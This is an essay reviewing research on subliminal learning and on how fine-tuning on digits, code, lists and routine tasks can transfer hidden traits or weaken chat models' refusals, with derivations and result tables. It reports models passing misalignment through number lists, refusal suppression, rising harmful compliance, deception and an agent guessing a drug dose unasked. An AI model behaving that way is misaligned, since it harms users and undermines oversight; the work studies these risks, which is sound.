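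The evidence is also mixed for traits more important than favorite animals, such as misalignment. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a student trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher gave malicious answers 29.55% of the time. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transfer misalignment but could not do so reliably in their models.

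### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem. If a student and a teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. (More exactly, it cannot move the student away.)

A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change from earlier fine-tuning. On a given input, each model computes a score for every possible next token. Let $J$ be the matrix that says how much each score changes when each weight changes. Then the teacher's scores differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, the step is

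$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's fine-tuning left its scores on that input unchanged, to this approximation. The input can be a list of numbers even if $\Delta$ came from training on text about owls, because the same weights produce both kinds of text.

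The argument needs several assumptions:

- The student starts from the weights that the teacher started from.
- The teacher has not moved far from them.
- The student takes a single small step of plain gradient descent.
- The student sees the teacher's full scores.

Training on digits violates most of these assumptions. It takes hundreds of steps, usually with an optimizer that rescales each step. The student also sees only the one number the teacher picked at each position. Over many samples, these numbers give the right gradient on average, but with a lot of noise.

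Even where the theorem holds, its guarantee is weak, because a step can have a positive component along $\Delta$ and still be almost perpendicular to it. The theorem also concerns only weights, so conclusions about behavior require a further assumption. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* assumes that the teacher's whole change came from one gradient step on its own task. In that case $\Delta$ points in the direction that lowers the loss on that task, so the student's step should lower it too. The same analysis shows that the student's step aligns less closely with $\Delta$ when the student copies only a few outputs, because those outputs leave out most of the information about how the teacher's weights changed.

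*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result that holds near the shared starting point. A bigger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but once the teacher is far away, nothing guarantees that the student's later steps will keep pointing toward it. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) makes the same point about the student's intermediate weights. Based on experiments with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, it attributes the transfer to alignment that lasts beyond the first step. Whether the alignment lasts therefore has to be measured in each case.

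The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment either. The owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions, so $\Delta$ was zero. Explaining that experiment requires an account of how instructions affect the numbers a model generates.

### How a trait gets into the numbers

Most numbers in the lists from a teacher model biased toward owls are numbers the ordinary model might have produced anyway. Schrodi and colleagues looked for the exceptions, which occur where teachers with different biases would produce different next tokens. They call these divergence tokens and found that the transferable signal is concentrated in them. On this account, a list of ten numbers may contain only one or two that carry the signal.

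The frequencies of the numbers also carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues reproduced much of the transfer in small Pythia models from frequencies alone. When they kept the shape of the frequency distribution but reassigned the frequencies to different numbers, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons, so it matters which numbers are common. In OLMo models of a billion parameters, frequencies alone kept only 5 to 36% of the effect, and in larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its lists removed most of it. The order of the numbers and their fit to the prompt seem to matter more in those models.

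Liu and colleagues try to explain how such faint signals add up. For each list $r$ that a teacher wrote in reply to a prompt $x$, they compute a preference gap, which is how much more probable the list is under the biased instruction than under neutral ones:

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{biased}, x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid \text{neutral}_k, x)$$

Here $K$ is the number of neutral instructions. A single gap can be negative, but the average over lists the biased teacher writes cannot be, and it is positive whenever the instruction changes the numbers at all. The student then trains to make these lists more probable without any instruction. It can do so by shifting its internal state toward the one the biased instruction would have produced. Liu and colleagues call this trait-direction drift, where "drift" means steady movement in one direction, the opposite of its meaning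 in other sections.

Liu and colleagues tested this account on single lists and on groups of lists. For single lists, the gap barely predicted how far one training step would move the student along the trait direction, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. They then sorted the lists by gap into ten groups and trained a separate student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was between 0.77 and 0.85. They conclude that the signal accumulates. It probably does, but the two sets of correlations aren't comparable, because averaging over a group cancels the noise in single lists and would raise the correlation even without accumulation. The gap also predicted students' behavior less well than it predicted their internal movement. Qwen students trained on lists with higher gaps named owls more often, but among Llama students only the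 group with the highest gaps stood out.

Gradients show a similarly weak signal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* compared the gradients from a cat-loving teacher's numbers with those from ordinary numbers. The difference between them had a small component along the internal direction that the cat instruction produces. (In the three chat models that this work examined, the trait transferred through low-rank adapters and not through full fine-tuning.)

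*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that much of the connection between numbers and cats inside a model is accidental. Its experiments added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer grew by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama, although the noise hardly changed the models' preferences. If transfer depended on meaningful links, such as cultural associations of certain numbers, the noise should have weakened it. The result fits the finding that number lists work best on models closely related to the teacher, since only those share its accidental connections.

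### Three sources of digits

These results suggest treating digits from different sources as different kinds of training data. For example, a preference-trained model might train on its own number lists, on lists from its SFT checkpoint, or on uniform random numbers.

For the model's own samples, a two-line derivation shows why the first gradient averages to zero. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to a list $y$. Then

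$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y)\right] &= \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, \frac{\nabla p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} \\ &= \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities of all possible lists always add up to one, so their sum cannot change.

The result holds only for unfiltered samples drawn at the model's ordinary probabilities, and only for the first step. After that, the weights have changed slightly, so the lists no longer come from exactly the current model. Noise also still affects training. AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so even a gradient that is pure noise can produce sizable steps, although these mostly cancel over time.

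If a filter keeps only lists in some set $A$, the same calculation gives an average gradient of $\nabla \log P_\theta(A)$, where $P_\theta(A)$ is the model's chance of producing something that passes. Training then pushes the model toward outputs that pass the filter. The push is weak for a model that nearly always writes valid lists, but it can be strong for harder tasks. Yanagisawa and colleagues also had models solve school mathematics problems and trained each model on its own correct solutions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 43% to 61%, and its probability of naming a dog fell from 19.9% to 11.0%. After training on its own number lists, that probability was 20.4%. The mathematics runs also used a larger adapter and fewer examples, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

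For the other sources, we can ask whether the first step has a component toward an earlier checkpoint. Let $p$ be the current model's probabilities for the next number, $p_e$ the earlier checkpoint's, and $q$ those of the source of the data. The gradient step is $\eta J^{\top}(q - p)$. If the two checkpoints are close enough for the linear approximation from the theorem, the step's component toward the earlier checkpoint has the same sign as

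$$C = \sum_n \left(q(n) - p(n)\right) \log\frac{p_e(n)}{p(n)} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p_e) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_e)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(a \,\Vert\, b) = \sum_n a(n)\log\frac{a(n)}{b(n)}$ measures how much worse $b$ predicts data from $a$ than $a$ itself does. It is never negative. For the model's own samples, $q = p$ and $C$ is zero, as before. For the earlier checkpoint's samples, $q = p_e$ and $C$ is the sum of two KL terms, which is positive unless the two checkpoints predict the same numbers. For uniform random numbers, $C$ is positive whenever the earlier checkpoint is at least as close to uniform as the current model.

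Suppose a model chooses among three numbers with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and its earlier checkpoint used 50%, 25% and 25%. $C$ is 0 for the model's own samples, 0.42 for the earlier checkpoint's samples and 0.65 for uniform random numbers. Random numbers give the stronger initial push toward the earlier checkpoint, even though it didn't produce them. Training on the checkpoint's samples would stop changing the probabilities on average once they reached 50%, 25% and 25%, while training on random numbers would continue until all three were equal. If the earlier checkpoint had been more lopsided than the current model, at 90%, 5% and 5%, $C$ for random numbers would be $-0.38$, and training on them would push the model away from that checkpoint.

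The three sets of lists would look equally empty to a person, but their average gradients differ. The first set's average gradient is zero. The second's pushes the model toward an earlier checkpoint, and the third's pushes it toward even probabilities, which may or may not lead past an earlier checkpoint.

These are predictions about one small step, and researchers have tested them only in part.

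| Source of the digits | Predicted first step | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | Zero on average | Neutral runs by Yanagisawa and colleagues: small changes, but with filtered lists |
| An earlier checkpoint's samples | Toward that checkpoint | Control runs by Tang and colleagues: no clear effect, but in base models only |
| Uniform random numbers | Toward even probabilities | Random runs by Yanagisawa and colleagues: weaker favorites, but no earlier checkpoint for comparison |

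The prediction for a model's own samples has the best support. Besides the number lists, the evidence includes a control with ordinary chat answers in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026). The team trained two chat models, each on its own answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and then tried 100 harmful requests. Harmful answers rose from 1 to 2 for Llama 2 and from 4 to 6 for Qwen2.5, which could easily be chance. This isn't a pure test, because the models generated their training answers by always taking the most probable next token instead of sampling.

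The closest test of training on an earlier checkpoint's samples used eight pretraining checkpoints of one small Pythia model. Tang and colleagues trained each checkpoint on neutral lists from each of the others. The probability of naming a dog differed from the result of training on the checkpoint's own lists by only 0.1 percentage points on average, and by 2.3 at most. This may be weak evidence against a pull toward the source, because the finished model names a dog only about 1% of the time, so the neutral checkpoints may have had hardly any difference to pass on. When the researchers planted a strong preference in an earlier checkpoint, training on its digits passed the preference to later ones. Teachers made from the checkpoint at step 85,000 affected some later checkpoints more than they affected the checkpoint they came from.

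In an analogous experiment on refusals, König and colleagues suppressed refusal in a teacher model by shifting its internal activations, then trained an unmodified copy on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests and its student with 60. After allowing for the control runs, the student had acquired 61% of the teacher's change. With Llama 2, a teacher that complied with 45 requests produced a student that complied with only 5, and the student's compliance rose clearly only when the teacher complied with nearly everything. Training a final model on output from an earlier checkpoint that refuses less might have a similar effect. The effect would probably be smaller with digits, though, because they can't openly show a teacher's looser manner as chat answers can.

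The prediction for random numbers depends on which checkpoint is more uniform. Ansari's base models were all more uniform than their tuned versions, so $C$ should be positive for a base model, but that comparison left out SFT checkpoints and lists of numbers. A base model may be too far from the finished chat model for the linear approximation to hold. For a model family with public checkpoints, such as Olmo 3, anyone could compute $C$ for each earlier stage without training a model, then train on random digits and see whether the other behaviors move the same way.

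## Refusals after training on code, lists and routine tasks

No one seems to have published a test of a chat model's refusals after training on digits or filler alone. The nearest evidence comes from tests of models trained on ordinary instructions, code, school mathematics and exam questions. Some of these datasets weaken refusals badly and others hardly at all.

### Ordinary instructions and code

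Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, for one epoch each on a public instruction dataset. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

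| Model and training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

General damage is an unlikely explanation, because a nonsensical answer would not get a 5. The loss was also uneven. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but didn't test them. The models may have forgotten their safety training, or a diet of purely helpful answers may have pushed them toward helpfulness at the expense of caution. (Data designed to remove safeguards does far more damage, but that is a separate problem.)

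Newer models have the same weakness, but only some data triggers it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca (programming tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They trained a rank-16 adapter for 200 steps on 1,600 examples in each run, and repeated each run with three seeds. They then used a judge model to count how many of 288 harmful requests each fine-tuned model complied with. The table averages the published results for each run over the three seeds.

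| Harmful requests complied with (%) | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 46.9 | 45.2 | 38.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 25.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3 | 65.7 | 49.5 | 82.5 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3 | 20.6 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0 | 23.0 | 38.2 | 9.0 | 28.4 | 0.3 |
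| Qwen3 14B | 1.4 | 20.6 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7 | 19.3 | 15.2 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 15.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Code-Alpaca comes closest to near-empty data, since requests for short programs have nothing to do with refusing. It still raised compliance in all eight models, and in Ministral it did more harm than the general instructions. When Cao and colleagues updated all the weights instead of an adapter, code raised compliance in Qwen3 8B to 62%, while Alpaca raised it to 47%. Individual runs varied a lot, though, with the three code runs of Qwen3 14B ending at 10%, 13% and 36%.

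The mathematics and exam runs had the same length and settings as the Alpaca runs, so they serve as controls. In Llama 3.1, compliance rose by 46 points with Alpaca and by less than half a point with MedQA. Nearly all of the loss of refusals therefore comes from something in the Alpaca data rather than from 200 steps of training. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model returns to the behavior of an earlier checkpoint whenever further training stops rewarding its refusals. It is still possible that only certain data cause such a return. Cao and colleagues didn't measure any earlier checkpoints, but the SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 13B are public, so someone could add that comparison.

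Forgetting looks less likely too, since internal measurements indicate that the weakened models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Cao and colleagues follow *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) in calling Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca instruction-style data, and GSM8K and MedQA task-style data. One reason the distinction might matter is that instruction sets, like the usual tests of harmful requests, are full of commands to write, explain or list something. A model trained to obey varied commands may become readier to obey any command, while training on word problems or exam questions may have less effect on how it responds to commands. If so, number lists could do more harm than their content suggests, because "continue this list with ten more numbers" is also a command. This is a guess, and OLMo 2 13B doesn't fit it well. That model lost far more of its refusals after training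 on mathematics than after training on code, and nobody has explained why.

Training can also change the form of a model's answers so much that its refusal rates before and after training can't be compared. Cao and colleagues tried their recipe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The original model finished its reasoning on 249 of the 288 harmful requests and complied with 44% of them. After training on the instruction-style data, it almost stopped reasoning, because the examples contained none. The judge then had to compare a direct answer with the end of a chain of reasoning, so the team left this model out of its main results.

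### Lists and mathematics

The layout of the training answers can matter as much as their subject. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for 25 steps on sets of 100 harmless examples. They repeated each run with five seeds and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers to 520 harmful requests. The original model gave no fully harmful answers.

| 100 training examples | Fully harmful answers | Standard deviation over seeds |
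|---|---|---|
| Random examples from Alpaca | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| List requests from Alpaca | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Mathematics from Alpaca | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Random problems from GSM8K | 41.0% | 17.5 |
| Random examples from Alpaca, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |

The first and last rows give the cleanest comparison because the questions and the information in the answers are the same, and only the layout differs. Even so, harmful answers more than quadrupled. Number lists have even less content than these examples, but they still have a layout, so their lack of content doesn't guarantee that they are safe.

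He and colleagues suggest that the first few words of an answer are responsible. A refusal usually opens with an apology, and a model trained to open with "1." may go straight to the first step instead. Two later findings fit this idea. After Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, it answered a request about robbing a bank with a numbered plan. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a model that had lost its refusals and started its answers with a fixed refusal-style phrase. This cut harmful compliance by 50% without further training, so the model could still refuse once it had begun to.

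A reply to a number-list request opens with a digit, while a refusal would open with "I" or "Sorry". Training on ten thousand such replies might make the model more likely to open other answers with a digit too. But the requests in these datasets are nearly identical, so the model may learn to open with a digit only when someone asks for numbers. A simple check is to measure the probability of each possible first token on harmful requests before and after training on digits.

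Training on mathematics has weakened refusals in some experiments but not in others. In He and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 answered 41% of harmful requests after training on only 100 GSM8K problems, but in Cao and colleagues' runs, 1,600 examples from the same dataset had no effect on seven of the eight models. Sturdier refusals in newer models may explain part of this difference, but they can't explain all of it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after adapter training on GSM8K, and Cao and colleagues found no loss at all in the same model. The experiments also differ in their training settings and safety tests, and perhaps in how each team formatted the problems.

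### New answers and the model's own answers

If the data causes the harm, the next question is which property of the data matters. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a team at the National Research Council Canada trained adapters on Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, using 14,624 questions each from Dolly and Alpaca. Training lasted five epochs, or more than 1,100 steps, and the team repeated each run with five seeds. They then counted how many of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench the models fulfilled. The rate rose substantially in every case.

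The team then trained a fresh copy of the Llama model on the model's own answers to the same questions, keeping the adapter and the number of examples the same. This copy fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than the one trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer after one epoch than before training, but slightly less safe by the end. The team published these results only as a graph, but the gap is much larger than the considerable variation between seeds. After four epochs on the original Dolly answers, the Llama model fulfilled 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed and the random sampling of its answers.

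The team concludes that new content causes the harm, not the mechanics of training. However, the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the base versions. If the team did use those, we can learn little from the experiment about losing preference training, because the models never had any. A base model often fails to answer requests of any kind, and training it on thousands of question-and-answer pairs would teach it to answer harmful requests along with the rest. Training it on its own rambling continuations would teach it much less about answering.

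Evidence from real chat models also supports this conclusion. In König and colleagues' control runs, two chat models kept nearly all of their refusals after training on their own answers to harmless prompts. Refusals can weaken when the answers come from another source, as in Cao and colleagues' Alpaca runs.

In the same paper, the Canadian team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the model gave harmful answers less often after training on Dolly or Alpaca. The team suspects that OpenAI adds its own safety measures. Results from open models may therefore not carry over to commercial services.

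Random digits are new to a model but unrelated to refusing. If newness alone weakens refusals, training on random digits should weaken them, while training on number lists the model wrote itself should not. Yanagisawa and colleagues found this pattern for favorite animals, but nobody has checked whether it holds for refusals.

One reason to expect a smaller effect on refusals is that training on text new to the model isn't enough to weaken them. The answers in GSM8K and MedQA were also written by other people, and training on them left refusals unchanged in most of the models.

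The second is that random digits contain less to learn than their loss suggests. Suppose that every number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. Then even a perfect model has an average loss of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ per number. A chat model's loss on such data splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\log 1000}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)}_{\text{learnable}}$$

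Here $q$ is the uniform distribution of the data and $p$ is the model's distribution. Only the second term can fall, and it reaches zero once the model gives every number the same probability. After that, the gradient averages zero and only noise moves the weights. Training on instruction data doesn't reach this point so early, because the model can keep learning how the answers in the data are written. The harm from training on digits might therefore happen mostly early and then level off, though nobody has tested this inference either.

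### Similarity to the safety data

Another explanation is that later training does the most harm when it resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by training Llama 2 base models into chat models on 52,000 general conversations mixed with 5,000 safe responses to harmful requests. For some models they chose the safety examples that most resembled the data of a later task, and for others the ones that least resembled it. They measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between a model's internal states at the end of each example.

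The later training used either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this training.

| Model and safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 7B, least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B, no safety examples | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
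| 13B, most similar | 16.7% | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| 13B, least similar | 10.3% | 48.7% | 70.0% |

The models with the least similar safety data ended up safer each time, whether the team used 5,000 safety examples or 1,000. But the effect is small. With about 300 test requests, a gap of 5 points is little more than one standard error. Part of the largest gap, 10.3 points in the 13B model after SAMSum, existed before the fine-tuning, when the two kinds of 13B model already differed by about 6 points on average. Models with random safety examples should have scored between the other two groups, but in three of the eight comparisons they did worse than both.

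More importantly, similarity leaves most of the harm unexplained. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, harmful answers in the 7B model rose by 38 points when the safety data was most similar to Alpaca and by 33 points when it was least similar. Digits and refusals have far less in common than any of these datasets do, so similarity gives no reason to expect digits to weaken refusals much. A test showing that they do would count against similarity as the main cause. The results with code already count against it to some extent, although nobody has measured how similar Code-Alpaca is to the safety data of the models it weakened.

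He and colleagues measured a different kind of similarity, between the gradients of harmless examples and those of harmful ones. If two gradients point in similar directions, a small step that makes the harmless answer more probable also makes the harmful one more probable. They found a cosine similarity of 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for GSM8K, against about $-0.04$ for random Alpaca examples. The order hints at a link, but all three values are close to zero. By this reasoning, a first step on the random examples should have made harmful answers slightly less likely, yet after a full run of 25 steps the model gave harmful answers to 13% of the harmful requests. Guo and colleagues tested the idea directly and found that 100 examples broke refusals to a comparable degree whether their gradients conflicted strongly with safety, conflicted weakly or came from a random selection. In their most affected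 model, harmful compliance reached 85.7%. Similar gradients may therefore add to the harm, but they aren't necessary for it.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca made the safety-trained models less safe, but it made the model without safety examples safer, from 63.3% to 55.3%. The models therefore became more alike in safety, as they would if Alpaca taught them all the same moderately compliant way of answering. A safety-trained model would then seem to be returning to its earlier unsafe behavior when it was learning something new.

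### Safety training that lasted

In one setting, safety training held up well. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system or a medical records database. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a 144-task benchmark in which another model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without saying to what. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a new dose and entered it in the records. After safety training, it asked for the amount.

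Plaut had planned to take agents that already behaved safely and see whether helpfulness training would spoil them. All of the open-weight models scored poorly on safety from the start, however, so the experiment needed a round of safety training first. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters went through DPO on pairs in which the safer of two attempts was the preferred one. They then went through a second round of DPO on pairs that favored the more helpful attempt. Persistence is the share of the safety gain that survives the second round:

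$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

$S$ is the average safety score, from 0 to 3, on tasks the model didn't train on. Persistence averaged 84% and ranged from 64% to 105% across models. Values above 100% are probably noise.

We can do the same calculation with Hsiung and colleagues' numbers, using Alpaca or SAMSum in place of helpfulness training. In their 7B models with 5,000 safety examples, only 22 to 41% of the safety gain persisted. Plaut cautions that the agent results open a new line of inquiry and don't contradict the work on chat models, but a difference this large needs an explanation.

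The most obvious difference is in the data. Plaut's two rounds used the same tasks and tools, so the second round kept the model in situations where caution applies. Helpfulness and safety scores were also almost uncorrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$), so the pairs did little to favor less careful behavior. By contrast, an instruction dataset like Alpaca has no risky situations, and every example shows an assistant complying at once.

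The training objectives also differ. In DPO, anything the two attempts have in common largely cancels out, and the second round used the safety-trained model as its reference. SFT has neither feature, so it also strengthens the habits that all the demonstrated answers share. But DPO alone doesn't guarantee that earlier training lasts. When Plaut used the same loss and the same kind of reference model but trained for helpfulness first, only 4 to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived the safety training.

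The measurements also differ. Studies of chat models count refusals of harmful requests, whereas ToolEmu mostly rewards checking and asking before acting on legitimate ones. A careful agent can still be fairly helpful, so caution and helpfulness conflict less than refusing and complying do. Plaut also raises the possibility that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much, in which case the high persistence would be weak evidence of how durable safety training is.

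The agent result is still not a good guide to fine-tuning on digits, because the second round of training was full of relevant content and used a loss that people rarely use for ordinary fine-tuning. A closer test would give the same safety-trained agents supervised fine-tuning on number lists or plain code. If they still asked about the metformin dose afterward, that would be much better evidence that safety training can survive near-empty data.

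## Opinions, character and style after unrelated training

Preference training also shapes a chat model's style, the opinions it states and the length of its answers, and developers use it to reduce unwanted behaviors. If further fine-tuning generally moved models back toward earlier checkpoints, all of these effects should weaken along with refusals. Researchers have tested several of them, but almost never with near-empty data. They usually fine-tuned on good advice, ordinary instructions or worked reasoning, which have little to do with the behavior being tested but still show an assistant responding to requests.

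### Hostile and dishonest answers

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as code with security holes, can make it malicious on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Studies of it usually include a control model fine-tuned on good answers.

The largest set of controls comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open chat models on 13 datasets of bad answers and on a control dataset for each, which gave 104 control adapters. Twelve of the control datasets pair the same prompts with good answers. The team then tested every model for eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans, and calculated a shift for each:

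$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers that show the misbehavior. A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means every answer now shows it, and a negative shift is an improvement.

The control adapters had an average shift of $-0.023$, with a standard deviation of 0.063, while the adapters trained on bad answers averaged 0.233. Hostility to humans is the most informative of the eight, because the original models showed it in at most 0.6% of their answers. Almost any change would raise a rate that low, yet the average shift was only 0.002. Deception changed the most, with a shift of $-0.114$. The original models gave deceptive answers about half the time, so this is a drop of roughly five percentage points. Training on good answers may have made the models somewhat more honest.

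One control adapter, Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, had a shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code data is the only control set that doesn't reuse its counterpart's prompts, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on code in general may explain part of the shift. A loss of refusals could also explain it, because four of the eight measures count help with a harmful request as misbehavior, and Cao and colleagues found that code training caused such a loss in a smaller Ministral model. The shift could also be due to chance, since there was only one seed per adapter.

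These controls are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make a model hostile. They are weaker evidence about training on digits, because the thousands of good answers in the controls' training data may help maintain good behavior. One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed even after training on bad answers, so we can learn little from its controls. The team compared each adapter only with the chat model it started from, not with an earlier checkpoint.

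An earlier experiment at OpenAI had a similar result. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on code and on eight kinds of advice, with 6,000 examples of each. In every area, the model became misaligned only when the training answers were incorrect. The team found the same pattern in a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

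This test is also a weak measure of reversion. The helpful-only version, which had no safety training, scored only 7% on the team's misalignment measure, so the score might have risen by only a few points even if fine-tuning on correct code had completely erased GPT-4o's safety training. The questions mostly test for malice, and a model can lose its refusals without becoming malicious.

Much smaller models of the same family did get high misalignment scores after training on correct answers. However, they also gave many incoherent answers, and Wang and colleagues attribute the scores to the models' limited ability.

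The team also tried to undo the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in GPT-4o, and 200 benign examples were enough to suppress it completely. The model again behaved as it had before the insecure code. This may be reversion, or the model may simply have moved toward its new data, since the benign examples themselves show a well-behaved assistant.

### Stated opinions

Opinions move when the new data has a slant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers to economics questions. Its answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Datasets on workplace policy and practical finance had the same kind of effect. A company's routine data can therefore have a political slant that nobody intended, and a change of opinion after training on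 it is not necessarily reversion.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a test whose training data was less political. Two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, labeled "coastal" and "southern", learned different preferences for sports teams and then rated their agreement with nine political statements. Neither moved clearly to the left or right. They gave similar ratings on most questions, but both occasionally took radical positions. When models with opposite training data change in the same way, the cause is probably fine-tuning itself or something the datasets share. Asking the base version of Qwen the same questions would show whether the radical answers resemble those of an earlier checkpoint.

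The type of later training also matters. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. They trained eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B by SFT, each on a different mixture of the two sides' answers. The copies ranged from always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. They then trained each copy further on a balanced mixture. SFT brought every copy close to an even split, while DPO on balanced pairs left the copies close to where they had started.

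The loss functions explain the difference. Suppose that half of the examples for a question favor answer A and half favor answer B. If $p$ is the model's probability for an answer and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its probability at the start of the second stage, the average losses are

$$\begin{aligned}L_{\text{SFT}} &= -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p(A) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p(B) \\ L_{\text{DPO}} &= -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-z), \qquad z = \beta\left(\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)\end{aligned}$$

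On balanced data, the SFT loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely, so training overwrites an opinion. The DPO loss is lowest at $z = 0$, where the odds between A and B are the same as at the start of the stage, so training preserves the opinion. Neither loss depends on any checkpoint from before the stage began, so neither directly favors a return to one.

A model's training history can still affect how easily its opinions can be changed. Liu and colleagues tried to change models' answers with prompts and by altering their internal activations or weights. In models that leaned Republican after both training stages, the two weight changes flipped 0% and 20% of the answers. In models that were neutral after the first stage and leaned Republican only after the second, they flipped 11% and 36%. An opinion that a later stage adds to a neutral model seems easier to change. This is consistent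 with models keeping some tendency to return to an earlier stage, but the experiment tested deliberate interventions, not training on unrelated data.

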